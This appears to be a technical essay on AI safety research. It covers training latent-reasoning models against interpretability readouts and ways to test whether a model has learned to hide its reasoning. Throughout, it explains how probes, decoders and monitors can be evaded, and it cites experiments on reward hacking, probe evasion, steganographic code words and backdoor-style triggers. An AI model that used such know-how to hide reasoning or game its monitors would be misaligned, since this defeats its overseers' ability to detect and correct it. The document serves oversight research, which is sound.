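The claim that training against readouts makes them less useful as a test needs less evidence. In an invented example, half of a developer's candidate models copy from answer keys. Before training against the readouts, 95 per cent of honest models and 10 per cent of copying ones have clean readouts, so a clean readout raises the chance that a model is honest from 50 per cent to about 90. After training, the figures might be 99 and 95 per cent, and a clean readout would raise the chance only to 51 per cent. The training might also have made most of the copying models honest, but the developer could no longer confirm this from the readouts.

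This loss applies to the monitor the developer trained against and to others with similar blind spots. Most of the disagreement is about how many other monitors have them.

### The case for using internals

Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, defends research on the technique without endorsing its use on frontier models. Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, points out that all training applies pressure to some imperfect measure of good behaviour. Developers already accept this for a model's outputs, and he sees no fundamental reason to forbid it for internals. Some goals may also be much easier to specify using internals, such as getting a model to do the right thing for the right reason rather than only because it knows someone is watching.

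He also doubts that there is yet a reliable test that training could spoil. He doesn't trust any existing lie detector, and he regards the interpretability results that Anthropic publishes with its models as experimental.

Nanda thinks the robustness a monitor needs depends on what else the model could learn. If the model can only do a task well by evading the monitor, training will strongly favor evasion. If it can do well another way, the monitor only has to be harder to evade than that alternative is to learn. In the pencil problem, a model that can already multiply has an easy alternative to copying, while one that can't is under much more pressure to hide its copying.

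One commenter on Nanda's post replied that a held-out detector is essential. A developer who trains on behaviour can still inspect what lies upstream of it, first the written reasoning and then the activations. But if the developer trains on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, the activations may now be obfuscated. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many techniques, and that if one kind of probe breaks, others may still work.

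Both points seem right, but the commenter's is stronger for latent reasoning. A latent reasoner has no written reasoning between its activations and its behaviour, so a developer who trains against its decoded states has one fewer level left to check. The developer can still read the same vectors in other ways, but these may share the decoder's blind spots.

Nanda is more worried about training against a tool that the developer keeps retraining, such as a probe refitted every 100 steps. Training against a fixed probe may leave the information readable by a new probe, but repeated refitting puts pressure on the model to become unreadable to probes in general. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that if the model's states stayed readable to a new probe once, they will probably stay readable again. Neither cites an experiment. The same worry would apply to a latent reasoner if the developer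 refitted the text decoder at every checkpoint and also penalised its readouts. Refitting is useful for monitoring, but penalising a decoder's readouts while refitting it could be worse than penalising those of a fixed decoder.

### Goodfire's proposal

In February 2026, Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, set out a programme for using them in training. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes breaking each training update into labelled parts and choosing which to apply. For example, a model trained on mathematics solutions written in pirate speech learns both the mathematics and the pirate speech. The developer can detect both in the update with a sparse autoencoder, which represents an activation as a sum of many learned features, and could then keep the mathematics and discard the pirate speech.

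Simply deleting the pirate direction from the gradient fails because training on the data still reinforces pirate speech, and the model learns another way to represent it. Goodfire says other algorithms can make the selection work, and it calls the principle "not fighting backprop". Similarly, in the pencil problem, a developer who blocks the "copy 39 from the key" direction would be working against the rest of the training as long as copying earns full marks.

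Goodfire suggests training with some interpretability techniques and testing with others, so that the tests remain an independent check. Sparse autoencoders and similar tools use little enough compute to run throughout training. Activation oracles and automated investigators, which use more, could be reserved for a thorough test before release. The company concedes that tools relying on the same assumptions about how models represent information may fail together, and it describes all such solutions as hypothetical. It is more optimistic about activation oracles because they are flexible. Bersia and Gaintseva's experiments give some reason for caution, because an oracle trained on a concealing model was the worst at reading the concealed word.

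Goodfire has a commercial interest in whether readouts are used as training signals. Its essay appeared around the time it announced a new funding round. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a post from July 2026, reports that the company had since opened a private beta of Silico, a platform for training language models. The launch included a reproduction of Goodfire's method for using probes as rewards. This commercial interest is a reason to want replications by researchers who aren't selling the method, though it doesn't make the company's results wrong.

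### Rewards and gradients

A developer can put a detector's score into the reward without letting gradients pass through the detector, an arrangement often called a detached probe. How much protection does this give? Let y be text that the model samples, R(y) the task reward, h_θ(y) the model's activations on that text, s the detector's score and β the weight of the penalty. The full gradient of the average reward after the penalty is

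E[ (R(y) − β · s(h_θ(y))) · ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x) ] − β · E[ ∇_θ s(h_θ(y)) ]

The first term changes which texts the model writes, and the second changes the activations that go with a text even if the text stays the same. Detaching the probe removes only the second term.

The second term matters because a network can represent the same computation in many ways. Suppose an activation is (2, 1) and a later layer reads it with the weights (3, 1), giving 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. Rotating both by 90 degrees turns them into (−1, 2) and (−1, 3), which also give 7. A probe that reads the first number now gets −1 instead of 2, but the model behaves as before. A gradient through the probe can push the model towards such a change, while detaching the probe removes that push because the change leaves the probability of every text the same.

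Researchers were still arguing in September 2026 about how much this helps. Sceptics think reinforcement learning reaches the same result more slowly, since it still rewards lies that the probe misses. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 is an undetected lie that gets more reward than an honest attempt, and each update multiplies the odds of such a lie by 1.05. The odds would be even after about 190 updates. Real training would first have to sample the lie, which could take a while, but large training runs sample many attempts.

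Defenders reply that the failure is at least of a different kind, and they are right that the gradient optimises what the model writes and affects its representations only indirectly. But the activations can still change, because the same weights produce both the activations and the text. According to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, about 30 per cent of the evasion in Gupta and Jenner's *RL-Obfuscation* persisted when the original and trained models processed identical text. That experiment used rewards without gradients through the detector, and it explicitly rewarded the model for harmful text that got past the probe, so the model had no honest alternative that earned a high reward.

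Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* is the best evidence that a detached probe can work. Probes identified false factual claims in text from Google's open model Gemma-3-12B-IT. The model then corrected or withdrew each flagged claim, and further probes graded these repairs to supply the reward. The probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model that processed the trained model's text, so the trained model could not improve its score by changing its activations unless its text also changed.

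After about 360 training steps, the probes worked as well on the trained model as on the original, and hallucinations had fallen by 58 per cent. Only about 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims. Repairs inserted into the text accounted for the rest, with about 12.5 points from their direct effect and 35 from stopping errors from leading to more errors. Goodfire concludes that changing the model's behaviour was easier than changing its representations. That seems plausible for hallucination, where the model can often just admit that it doesn't know. The result is weaker evidence about a model that gets more reward by copying from an answer key and hiding it.

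### Why the protection may not carry over to latent states

In Goodfire's system, the model in training can affect the probe only through the text it writes. A latent reasoner has no such text between its states and the decoder. If a frozen copy processes only the problem and the answer, the monitor never receives the reasoner's chain of states. If the copy generates its own chain, the readouts describe the copy's reasoning rather than the reasoner's. The developer could feed the reasoner's states into the frozen copy, but then a change in those states could once again lower the score.

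A detached penalty also behaves oddly in a standard latent reasoner. Coconut's states involve no random choice, so for a given problem every attempt has the same states and the same expected penalty. Suppose four attempts at the pencil problem earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, and each loses 0.5 because the readout mentions the key. The rewards become 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Once training subtracts the average, the results are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, exactly as they would be without the penalty. More generally, for fixed states z,

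E[ s(z) · ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x, z) ] = s(z) · ∇_θ Σ_y π_θ(y | x, z) = 0

because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1. If the decoder samples different words each time, this adds noise to the rewards but has no effect on average.

The penalty works only if the developer lets it reach the states. The developer can do this by differentiating through a probe or, for a text decoder, by using the estimator given earlier. A third option is to add random noise to the states and reward the versions that score well. For example, the reasoner might produce a value of 2, with noisy versions of 1.5 and 2.5. If the monitor flags only 2.5, training moves the value towards 1.5. No gradient passes through the detector, but the reward now acts directly on the vector the detector reads.

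Using a readout as a reward instead of backpropagating through it offers much less protection for latent reasoning than for text, because a penalty either has no effect on average or trains the latent states themselves. Hybrid models, which write some tokens between latent steps, are a partial exception. A detached penalty on their later states can change which tokens they write, with the same advantages and risks as in ordinary models. These conclusions follow from the training formulas, and no experiment on latent reasoners seems to have tested them.

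### Separating what the monitor reads from what the reward trains

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) agrees that straightforwardly training language models against interpretability tools is almost certainly a very bad idea. Byrnes makes an exception for a different kind of system, modelled on his account of the human brain. People can react emotionally to the belief that a distant friend is suffering, without seeing or hearing the friend. Byrnes infers from this that something in the brain reads a learned belief and turns it into a reward.

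His argument goes as follows:

1. The system keeps beliefs and desires in separate parts. Beliefs include its model of the world and its possible plans. Desires assign each thought or plan a score for how good it is.

2. The beliefs learn from prediction errors. If the system expects rain and the day stays dry, the error changes the beliefs.

3. The desires learn from reward.

4. A monitor reads the beliefs, and its output affects the reward.

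5. The reward changes the desires but does not directly change the beliefs, so no gradient pushes the beliefs to become harder to read.

On 13 February 2026, Byrnes added a correction. Suppose the beliefs already contain one deceptive plan that sets off the monitor and another that doesn't. If the second plan happens to occur, the system earns more reward and learns to repeat it. The reward can also gradually strengthen a plan that evades the monitor only partly. It can't directly create an undetectable plan that the beliefs don't contain. Byrnes accepts that the approach may fail and calls it only "not-obviously-doomed".

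He thinks that human social instincts fail in a similar way. He gives the example of some autistic adults who find the innate reaction to eye contact overwhelming and learn to avoid triggering it, though they may understand what the other person feels very well. They still have the accurate belief, but it no longer triggers the reaction. Similarly, a latent reasoner's state would still contain the number from the key, but nothing in that state would trigger the monitor.

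An ordinary latent reasoner doesn't meet Byrnes's condition. The function f that produces z_1 and z_2 also produces the answer, using the same weights θ. A reward for the answer therefore changes the states, even if the monitor has no gradient of its own. Freezing the weights that produce the states and training only separate answer weights would prevent this. But the monitor's score would then not depend on the answer weights, so the penalty could not train them.

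A design closer to Byrnes's would use a frozen generator to propose several latent chains and a separate selector, trained on the task reward and the monitor's score, to choose between them. Suppose the generator produces eight independent chains per problem, and each has a 4 per cent chance of copying from the key without the monitor noticing. About 28 per cent of problems (1 − 0.96^8) will then have at least one such chain. A random choice would pick such a chain 4 per cent of the time. A selector that learned to recognise these chains could raise that to 28 per cent, but no further, because it can't create new ones.

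That limit is the main advantage of the separation, and it lasts only while the generator stays frozen. If a developer later trained the generator on the chains that the selector had chosen, the monitor's judgements would shape the generator's latent states. The drawback of freezing the generator is that it also can't learn better ways to reason.

A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested gradient routing, which restricts chosen training updates to chosen parts of a network. Rewards based on a monitor would change only the parameters responsible for desires. In symbols, parameter j would receive

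θ_j ← θ_j − η · (g_task,j + m_j · g_monitor,j)

where η is the learning rate, g_task and g_monitor are the gradients from the task and the monitor, and the mask m_j is 1 for parameters that the monitor may change and 0 for the rest. The commenter doubts that such parameters already exist, and asks whether developers would have to build in the separation during pretraining and whether training would find a way around it.

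Latent reasoning makes the choice of mask harder. In an ordinary transformer, a probe at layer 20 reads a state that later layers can affect only through earlier tokens. In Coconut, the last layer's output goes back into the first layer, so every layer helps produce every later state. Giving any layer in the loop a mask of 1 therefore lets the monitor's gradient affect what the monitor reads. Only components outside the loop avoid this, such as a separate selector or weights that the model uses only after its last latent step. Gradient routing could enforce a separation that the architecture already has, but it wouldn't create one in a standard latent reasoner.

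### Conditions for an exception

Mowshowitz's rule, as he states it, allows no exceptions. Byrnes would allow one for language models if interpretability became reliable enough to detect every bad thought, which he considers unlikely. Others set less demanding conditions.

The most widely shared condition for training on a readout is that a second monitor be kept out of training. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, drawing on the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, argues that any measure may be a candidate to train on as long as measures uncorrelated with it are kept for validation. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) tests a version of this by training Gemma-3-1B against one set of probes and checking whether independently trained probes stay accurate. Toxicity is an easier test case than hidden intent, though, because toxic text is visible in the output.

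According to the July post, probes are safer to train against than monitors of written reasoning, partly because developers can hold out probes from other layers and partly because people never relied on reading raw activations. Decoded readouts have only the first advantage, since developers can hold out another decoder but people do read the readouts. Penalising them would damage a source of information that human reviewers use.

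An exception also needs ground truth that doesn't depend on any monitor. In the pencil problem, planting a wrong number in the key provides it. If checking against ground truth were cheap enough to do on every attempt, the developer could reward the result directly and wouldn't need the readout. Developers will most want a readout when the truth is expensive to establish, so it is more realistic to require checks on a random sample. Goodfire estimates that its probes cost about one ninetieth as much per repair as a language model with web search. Having that model check one repair in 90 would therefore roughly double the grading cost, which looks affordable.

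*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* describes an experiment in which ariaw and colleagues trained a model on coding problems where it could access its own evaluation function. A penalty from a probe that was about 80 per cent accurate eliminated reward hacking in all runs, although in a minority of them the model showed signs of evading the probe. The probe did better than a ground-truth monitor deliberately degraded to 90 per cent accuracy. A detector's accuracy before training may therefore be a poor guide to how well it works as a reward.

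A developer who kept the checkpoint from before the pressure, along with its decoder, could compare the pressured model with it and return to it if the exception failed. Applying the pressure at the end of training would also help. If capability training continues afterwards, it can strengthen whatever behaviour escaped the penalty, and applying the penalty again would again select for behaviour that escapes it.

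A limit on drift would restrict how far training may move the model from that checkpoint. Developers often impose such limits on a model's text by penalising changes in the probability of its outputs. For a latent reasoner, the limit would also have to cover the states, for instance by keeping E‖z_k(θ) − z_k(θ_0)‖² below some value, where θ_0 is the original weights. Even a strict limit could allow a short hidden message. If a state has 2,048 numbers of typical size 1, and training hides seven bits by shifting seven of them by 1, the squared change is 7, or about 0.34 per cent of the state's squared length. A drift limit is probably more useful against long hidden plans than against a copied number.

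| Condition | Tested on ordinary models | Status for latent reasoners |
|---|---|---|
| A second monitor, unused in training | In small experiments with probes | Proposed only |
| Ground truth on a sample of attempts | Yes, in coding experiments | Planted keys could supply it |
| An earlier checkpoint and decoder | Older oracles read some concealed words better, but without a penalty on readouts | Proposed only |
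| A limit on drift | In common use for text | Proposed only, and must cover the states |
| A detector on a frozen copy | Yes, for hallucinations | Doesn't carry over directly |
| Little pressure, with an early stop | Early gains in Baker and colleagues' experiment, then obfuscation | No known safe amount |
| A frozen generator with a separate selector | No known test | Proposed only |

The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. A commenter on Nanda's post complained that laboratories tend to assume a useful method causes no obfuscation until someone shows otherwise, and argued that the laboratories should have to show it is safe first. Nanda thinks outside researchers could easily demonstrate obfuscation where it occurs, and that this is a reason to do the experiments. For latent reasoning, these positions are compatible. The missing experiment described earlier would be worth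 running on a small latent reasoner, with planted keys and a held-out decoder, but nothing yet justifies training a model that people will rely on against a readout.

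## Testing whether a model has begun to hide its reasoning

A developer who runs that experiment, or discovers that a monitor's score has leaked into a reward, has to find out whether the model improved or only began to look better. Both outcomes produce clean readouts, so the developer has to measure the behaviour in some other way before and after the training change.

### The order of the test

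1. Establish the behaviour without using the readouts. For the pencil problem, a wrong number in the answer key does this. Label every case before anyone looks at its readout, so that a clean readout can't influence the label.

2. Record how well the decoder and monitor work. The labels give the monitor's recall (the share of misbehaving cases that it flags) and its false-positive rate (the share of other cases that it flags). Fix the score at which it raises an alarm, then save the reasoner, decoder and monitor.

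3. Apply the training change to one copy of the reasoner. Give a control copy the same amount of training without the monitor.

4. Measure the behaviour of both copies, again without readouts. Then run the saved decoder and monitor on them with the same alarm threshold.

An experiment on written reasoning shows why the developer needs to measure both the share of hacks a monitor catches and the share of other attempts it wrongly flags. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to pass visible coding tests while evading a monitor. A frozen monitor caught only 1.4 per cent of its hacks. One version of a recovery method, meant to make the reasoning informative again, raised the share caught to 54.5 per cent, but the monitor then flagged 20.1 per cent of the attempts that weren't hacks. At those rates, if 30 of 1,000 attempts were hacks,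 the monitor would flag about 16 of them and about 195 of the other attempts.

### A thousand cases

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 problems before and after the training pressure. The table shows two invented results, ignoring false alarms for now.

| | Cases of misbehaviour | Recall | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before pressure | 300 | 90% | 270 | 30 |
| After, mostly hiding | 280 | 40% | 112 | 168 |
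| After, real improvement | 30 | 90% | 27 | 3 |

Flags fall by 59 per cent in the hiding case and by 90 per cent in the improvement case. Either fall would look like good news to someone who had only the flags. The number of flags is the number of misbehaving cases multiplied by recall, so neither can be worked out from the flags alone. In the hiding case, someone who assumed that recall was still 90 per cent would conclude from the 112 flags that there were about 124 misbehaving cases, less than half the original number, when there are actually 280.

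False alarms make the flags even harder to interpret. If the monitor flags 5 per cent of innocent cases, 89 per cent of its flags are correct before the training pressure. After the real improvement, it produces 27 correct flags and about 48 false ones, so only 36 per cent are correct. The percentage falls because there is much less misbehaviour to find, not because the monitor has changed.

Recall can also mislead. If training stopped the misbehaviour in the 270 flagged cases and did not change the other 30, recall would drop from 90 per cent to zero without the model hiding anything new. Running the same problems before and after training helps to detect this. In the hiding example, the monitor misses 168 cases after training, at most 30 of which it also missed before. In the other 138 or more, either the monitor used to flag the misbehaviour or the model used to behave. If the monitor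 used to flag most of these, hiding becomes the likely explanation.

Success also makes recall harder to measure, because fewer misbehaving cases remain. With 27 of 30 such cases flagged, a 95 per cent confidence interval for recall runs from about 74 to 97 per cent. The developer would need around 10,000 problems to collect 300 misbehaving cases again.

### Ground truth from paired prompts

A planted key is one way to establish the behaviour. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* used another, giving the model each problem twice, once with a hint in which the user suggests an answer. The researchers labelled a case as hint-reliant (Y = 1) under this rule:

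Y = 1 if the answer matches the hint when the hint is given but not when it is left out. Otherwise Y = 0.

The hints were always correct. Wrong hints would have made the task too easy, because a monitor could detect reliance just by checking whether the model gave the suggested answer. But with correct hints, a model that copies 39 when it would have reached 39 anyway counts as not relying on the hint. Putting a wrong number in the key would reveal the copying, but the developer would then have to hide the final answer from the monitor to find out how much the readout helps.

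The study tested CODI and SIM-CoT models built on a 1-billion-parameter Llama. The released arithmetic models didn't use the hints, and hints lowered CODI's accuracy from 55.5 to 30.7 per cent. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the models to use hints, after which a hint raised CODI's accuracy from 54.4 to 94.5 per cent. They saved checkpoints during this training to get models that relied on hints to different degrees.

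They then trained monitors on the labels. Some read only the problem and the answer, and others also read decoded latent states. A probe read the activations at the answer tokens instead of the latent states. The scores below are AUROC, the probability that a monitor rates a random hint-reliant case higher than a random case that is not hint-reliant. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The scores on familiar problems are calculated from the published scores on new problems and the published changes.

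| Reasoner and monitor | Arithmetic | New arithmetic set | Question answering | New question set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI, answer only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI, logit lens | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI, probe | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT, answer only | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT, logit lens | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT, trained decoder | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
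| SIM-CoT, probe | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

On arithmetic, the logit lens helped noticeably, while SIM-CoT's own decoder added little to what the answer already revealed. For one problem about newspaper deliveries, the decoded steps included "216/3=72" and other irrelevant calculations, but none produced 193, which was both the hint and the model's answer. In question answering, decoded text made almost no difference. The trained decoder had collapsed on this task and turned every state into a phrase beginning with "People".

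Results from models that wrote out their reasoning suggest why arithmetic was easier to monitor. In arithmetic, the model's answer contradicted its last calculation in 79 per cent of hint-reliant cases and 4 per cent of others. In question answering, the reasoning never mentioned the chosen option in 26 per cent of hint-reliant cases and 7 per cent of others. A model can easily write a plausible case for whichever option the user suggested, but it can't use correct arithmetic to reach a wrong number, such as 41 for 48 − 9.

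These are baselines for small models that learned to follow hints on purpose. Nobody trained them against a monitor, and the researchers list the effect of such pressure as an open question. Even without that pressure, the probe's AUROC for SIM-CoT fell from 0.78 to 0.53 because the questions came from a different dataset. A developer who tested on one set of problems before the pressure and another set afterwards could easily mistake such a drop for hiding. AUROC also doesn't depend on the alarm threshold. If training lowered every score by the same amount, AUROC would stay the same while the monitor stopped raising alarms, so the developer should also track recall at the original threshold.

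A low score on hints may also mean that the activations contain little relevant information. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model, 30 multiple-choice questions with a square marking the right option, then one with the square on a wrong option. When the model got that last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether it had caused the error. They then checked whether NLA readouts could have revealed this. The readouts' performance stopped improving after the first 100 training iterations, and none of the changes they made to the NLA recipe helped. They suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt.

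### Ground truth from triggers

A model's reliance on a hint eventually shows in its answer, but a model can also reason immorally and still behave well. *Ulterior Motives* created this situation in a Coconut-style version of GPT-2, using MoralChain, a set of 12,000 social scenarios, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning. Training paired one trigger token, the arming trigger, with immoral reasoning. A second, the release trigger, let that reasoning affect the output.

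| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning taught | Moral outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | 94.2% |
| Arming only | Immoral | 91.7% |
| Release only | Moral | 93.8% |
| Both | Immoral | 12.4% |

A misaligned latent state can be defined by the model's behaviour, without decoding the state. A state is armed if adding the release trigger would make the output immoral. With only the arming trigger, the outputs look nearly the same as with no trigger, so a monitor has to detect the difference in the latent states.

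The study trained a separate probe for each of the six latent states to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with the release trigger alone. It then tested whether the same probes could distinguish prompts with the arming trigger from prompts with no trigger.

| Latent state | Accuracy on the training conditions | Accuracy after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| z_1 | 97.2% | 89.4% |
| z_2 | 96.8% | 84.7% |
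| z_3 | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| z_4 | 93.4% | 71.2% |
| z_5 | 91.2% | 64.8% |
| z_6 | 88.7% | 58.3% |

*Ulterior Motives* explains the decline as the model planning the immoral action early, then suppressing it and settling on the moral one. But in both training and transfer, the arming trigger appears in every prompt labeled armed and in no others. The probes could partly be detecting a trace of that token, which might also fade over six steps. Adding a third trigger that appears equally often but doesn't affect the reasoning would help rule this out.

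The model was never trained against the probes, so their fall from 89.4 to 58.3 per cent isn't obfuscation. It shows that a monitor's performance depends heavily on which state it reads. A monitor that read only z_6 would have seemed almost useless before any training pressure. If pressure then moved the immoral reasoning from z_1 to z_2, a monitor that read only z_1 would wrongly suggest that the reasoning had disappeared. The developer should therefore record performance at every state before applying pressure.

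Averaging the states takes less compute than reading each one, but it can dilute a signal that appears in only one of them. Bazzani and Mossing tested averaging on ordinary activations and found that NLAs recovered a secret word less often as the number of averaged positions grew. They also gave Qwen clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases where it made up a result without admitting it. In those cases, averaging helped until the window became longer than the invented passage. Broken tools are also a convenient source of ground truth, because a result that no tool returned can't be real.

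### Fitting a new decoder

When the saved decoder's recall falls, the developer can fit a new one to the pressured reasoner. If the new decoder finds the behaviour, the information is still in the states, but in a form the saved decoder can't decode. Ordinary training can also cause this change in form. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that a frozen probe became less accurate as a model's representations drifted. If recall falls just as far on the control copy, drift is enough to explain the drop.

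A new decoder that doesn't mention the answer key provides much weaker evidence, because decoders fitted to concealing models have failed to report what those models concealed. One that does mention it may also be wrong. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that NLA readouts become more useful for predicting a model's behaviour as training continues, but also gain unsupported details. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* tested a released NLA for a Qwen model by changing salient, specific claims one at a time and checking whether the rebuilt activation depended on them. It detected dependence for only about 2 per cent of the claims.

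Comparing decoders trained for different lengths of time can also produce a false alarm. Bazzani and Mossing tracked 12 NLAs over 500 iterations. Scores on all their tests rose sharply over the first 100, but the NLAs then got worse at naming the method behind a mathematics answer and the period of a historical text, even though reconstruction kept improving. The researchers think details useful for rebuilding the activation may have displaced details useful to an auditor. A new decoder trained for 500 iterations could therefore miss something that an old one trained for 100 had found, even if the reasoner hadn't changed.

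To limit these problems, the developer can train the new decoder on the same amount of data and for the same number of steps as the old one, and fit another decoder to the control copy. The honest cases should include problems where the key is present but the planted number shows that the model didn't use it. If the new decoder mentions copying as often in those cases as in cases where the model did copy, its mentions aren't evidence of copying.

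### Probing other layers

A Coconut state is the output of the model's last layer, so information that has disappeared from what the decoder reads may remain in the activations of an earlier layer. Bazzani and Mossing's basic NLA, trained on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, recovered six secret words more reliably when they gave it activations from an early layer. A version that received activations from layers 8 to 35 together did better on those words than the basic one.

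In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The logit lens recovered the English words best around layer 58, and transcripts from layer 40 were much worse. They used light fine-tuning to teach the cipher, which probably left the model's English representations largely in place. They warn that encoded reasoning learned through reinforcement learning might be harder to read.

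Searching many layers also produces chance findings. With 28 layers and six latent states, a developer could train 168 probes. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, about eight of them would appear to detect hidden reasoning in a model that has none. The developer should choose the best probe on one set of cases and report its performance on another.

Even a reliable probe may detect the number in the answer key whether or not the model uses it, because the number is part of the prompt. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar problem with one type of probe, which detected that the prompt called for deception but not whether the model had carried it out. Such a probe can still indicate that a model is operating under deceptive instructions, but it can't establish that misbehaviour has continued after training, so the behavioural labels have to come first.

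### Rebuilding a state from its readout

If the decoder is an NLA, the developer can test whether the readout contains everything the model uses. The rebuilder turns the description of z_k into a new state ẑ_k, and the model continues from ẑ_k instead of z_k. If the description omits something the later steps use, the model's behaviour should change.

The invented figures below are for a reasoner that copies from the answer key in 40 per cent of cases.

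| Reasoner | Accuracy with no key, original → rebuilt states | Copies a wrong key, original → rebuilt states |
|---|---|---|
| Before pressure | 70% → 62% | 40% → 35% |
| Control copy | 70% → 60% | 40% → 33% |
| Pressured copy | 70% → 61% | 40% → 4% |

When the latent state is converted to text and back, arithmetic works about as well as it did before the training pressure, but copying mostly fails. The readouts evidently contain what the model needs for the calculation, while the number from the key is held in a part of the state that they don't describe. This pattern would be good evidence of steganographic encoding.

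Rebuilding usually causes small losses like those in the other rows, because an NLA's text never captures the whole state. Errors accumulate along a chain. If each rebuilt state independently preserved 95 per cent of answers, replacing six of them would preserve about 74 per cent. It therefore helps to test replacing one state at a time as well. It also helps to add random noise e to the original state, with ‖e‖ = ‖z_k − ẑ_k‖. If noise of that size also stops the copying, the copying may just be fragile.

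The test can also miss hiding. A model may read the key directly from the prompt when it writes its answer, in which case changing the latent states won't affect the copying. The developer can check for this by substituting states from a different problem. If the model still copies, the rebuilt-state test provides little evidence about that behaviour.

Having another model reword the description before rebuilding helps keep a private code from carrying information into the rebuilt state. When Denamganaï tried this with a released NLA, rewording worsened the reconstruction by only 2.1 per cent as much as using a description of another activation did, so this NLA doesn't seem to depend on a private code. If an NLA ignores the length of an activation, the developer should also give every rebuilt state the same typical length, because restoring each original length would pass along information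 that wasn't in the text.

A readout can pass the rebuilt-state test and still be false, a limit of reconstruction that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also stresses. The test seems to be untried on latent reasoners under training pressure, so nobody knows how large the ordinary losses would be.

### Measuring what a reader can't use

Hidden information helps a model only if it lets the model do something that an outside reader of the same text couldn't. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, turn this idea into a measure. They give a signal Z, such as a chain of thought, to two models. The Receiver can decode anything hidden in it. The Sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. With U for a model's score on a chosen auditing task,

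I_rec = U_rec(with Z) − U_rec(without Z)

I_sen = U_sen(with Z) − U_sen(without Z)

steganographic gap = I_rec − I_sen

normalised gap = 1 − I_sen / I_rec

The normalised gap is 0 when both models gain equally from the signal and 1 when only the Receiver gains. In one experiment, a model that tracked coin flips learned to write "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. Its own reasoning raised its accuracy by 52 percentage points. A Sentinel that could decode only "Sun" and "Moon" gained 37 points, for a normalised gap of 1 − 37/52 = 0.29. With a Sentinel that could decode none of the code words, the gap was 0.92.

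The result depends on which model serves as the Sentinel and how long it can think. A much smaller Sentinel sometimes gained more from readable reasoning than the Receiver did, because it started out worse at the task, and this made the gap between their gains negative. Giving the Sentinel more time to think narrowed the gap, as the Sentinel worked out the code. The developer must also be able to replay the signal, test the resulting decisions safely and observe their effects during the test, so the measure would miss a hidden message that the model uses only later.

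A gap of zero doesn't mean the text is candid, either. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications from biased data while penalising any mention of nationality. It learned to write about English applicants in a negative tone and Welsh applicants in a positive one. There was no positive gap, because the Sentinel could use the tone at least as well as the Receiver.

All these experiments concern written text. One way to adapt the measure to a latent reasoner is to give the Receiver the latent states and the Sentinel only the readouts. Because the two no longer get the same signal, the gap between them includes decoder error as well as hiding, so the developer has to compare it with the gap measured before the training pressure was applied.

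If the auditing task is to solve the pencil problem, a readout with honest working helps the Sentinel reach 39, and the gap is small even if the reasoner copied its answer. A better task is to predict what the reasoner will answer when the key contains a wrong number that the Sentinel can't read. Suppose the reasoner copies the wrong number in 40 of 100 such problems and answers the other 60 correctly. Without readouts, the Sentinel does the arithmetic and predicts 60 answers correctly. The Receiver also predicts 60 correctly without the states and all 100 with them.

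Before the pressure, 36 readouts reveal the copied number, so the Sentinel's score rises to 96 and the normalised gap is 1 − 36/40 = 0.1. If only two readouts reveal it afterwards, the score is 62 and the gap is 0.95. If the model has really stopped copying in all but two cases and the readouts reveal both, the gap is zero. That zero is based on only two cases, so the developer should report I_rec and I_sen along with the ratio.

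### Using monitors together

A second monitor helps most when it catches cases that the first one misses. If two monitors catch 70 and 50 per cent of misbehaviour and their errors are independent, together they miss 15 per cent. If the stronger monitor already catches everything the weaker one does, they still miss 30 per cent. False alarms also add up, so two independent monitors that each have a false-positive rate of 5 per cent together flag nearly 10 per cent of innocent cases.

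NLA readouts and written reasoning overlap only partly. Researchers compared them using language models that judged whether coding agents had hacked their rewards. When the two disagreed, the judges' written reasoning was right more often, but the NLA readouts revealed some hacks that the reasoning missed. An activation probe did best overall. A small language model with no training for the task performed at or near chance when reading the NLA text, while a simple word-counting classifier trained on labelled examples detected some of the signal.

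Those readouts described the activations of the judge, not those of the agent that had hacked its reward, and neither model reasoned in latent states. The readouts support using several monitors but don't show how much an NLA would add for a model that does. For such a model, the practical combination is a decoder, a probe and a behavioural test.

Developers can use disagreement between monitors to choose which cases to examine. For example, if a decoder and a probe usually flag the same cases before the training pressure, but only the probe flags them afterwards, those are the cases to examine. At least one monitor in the final comparison should come from the reserved group that has never influenced training.

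### What to do with the result

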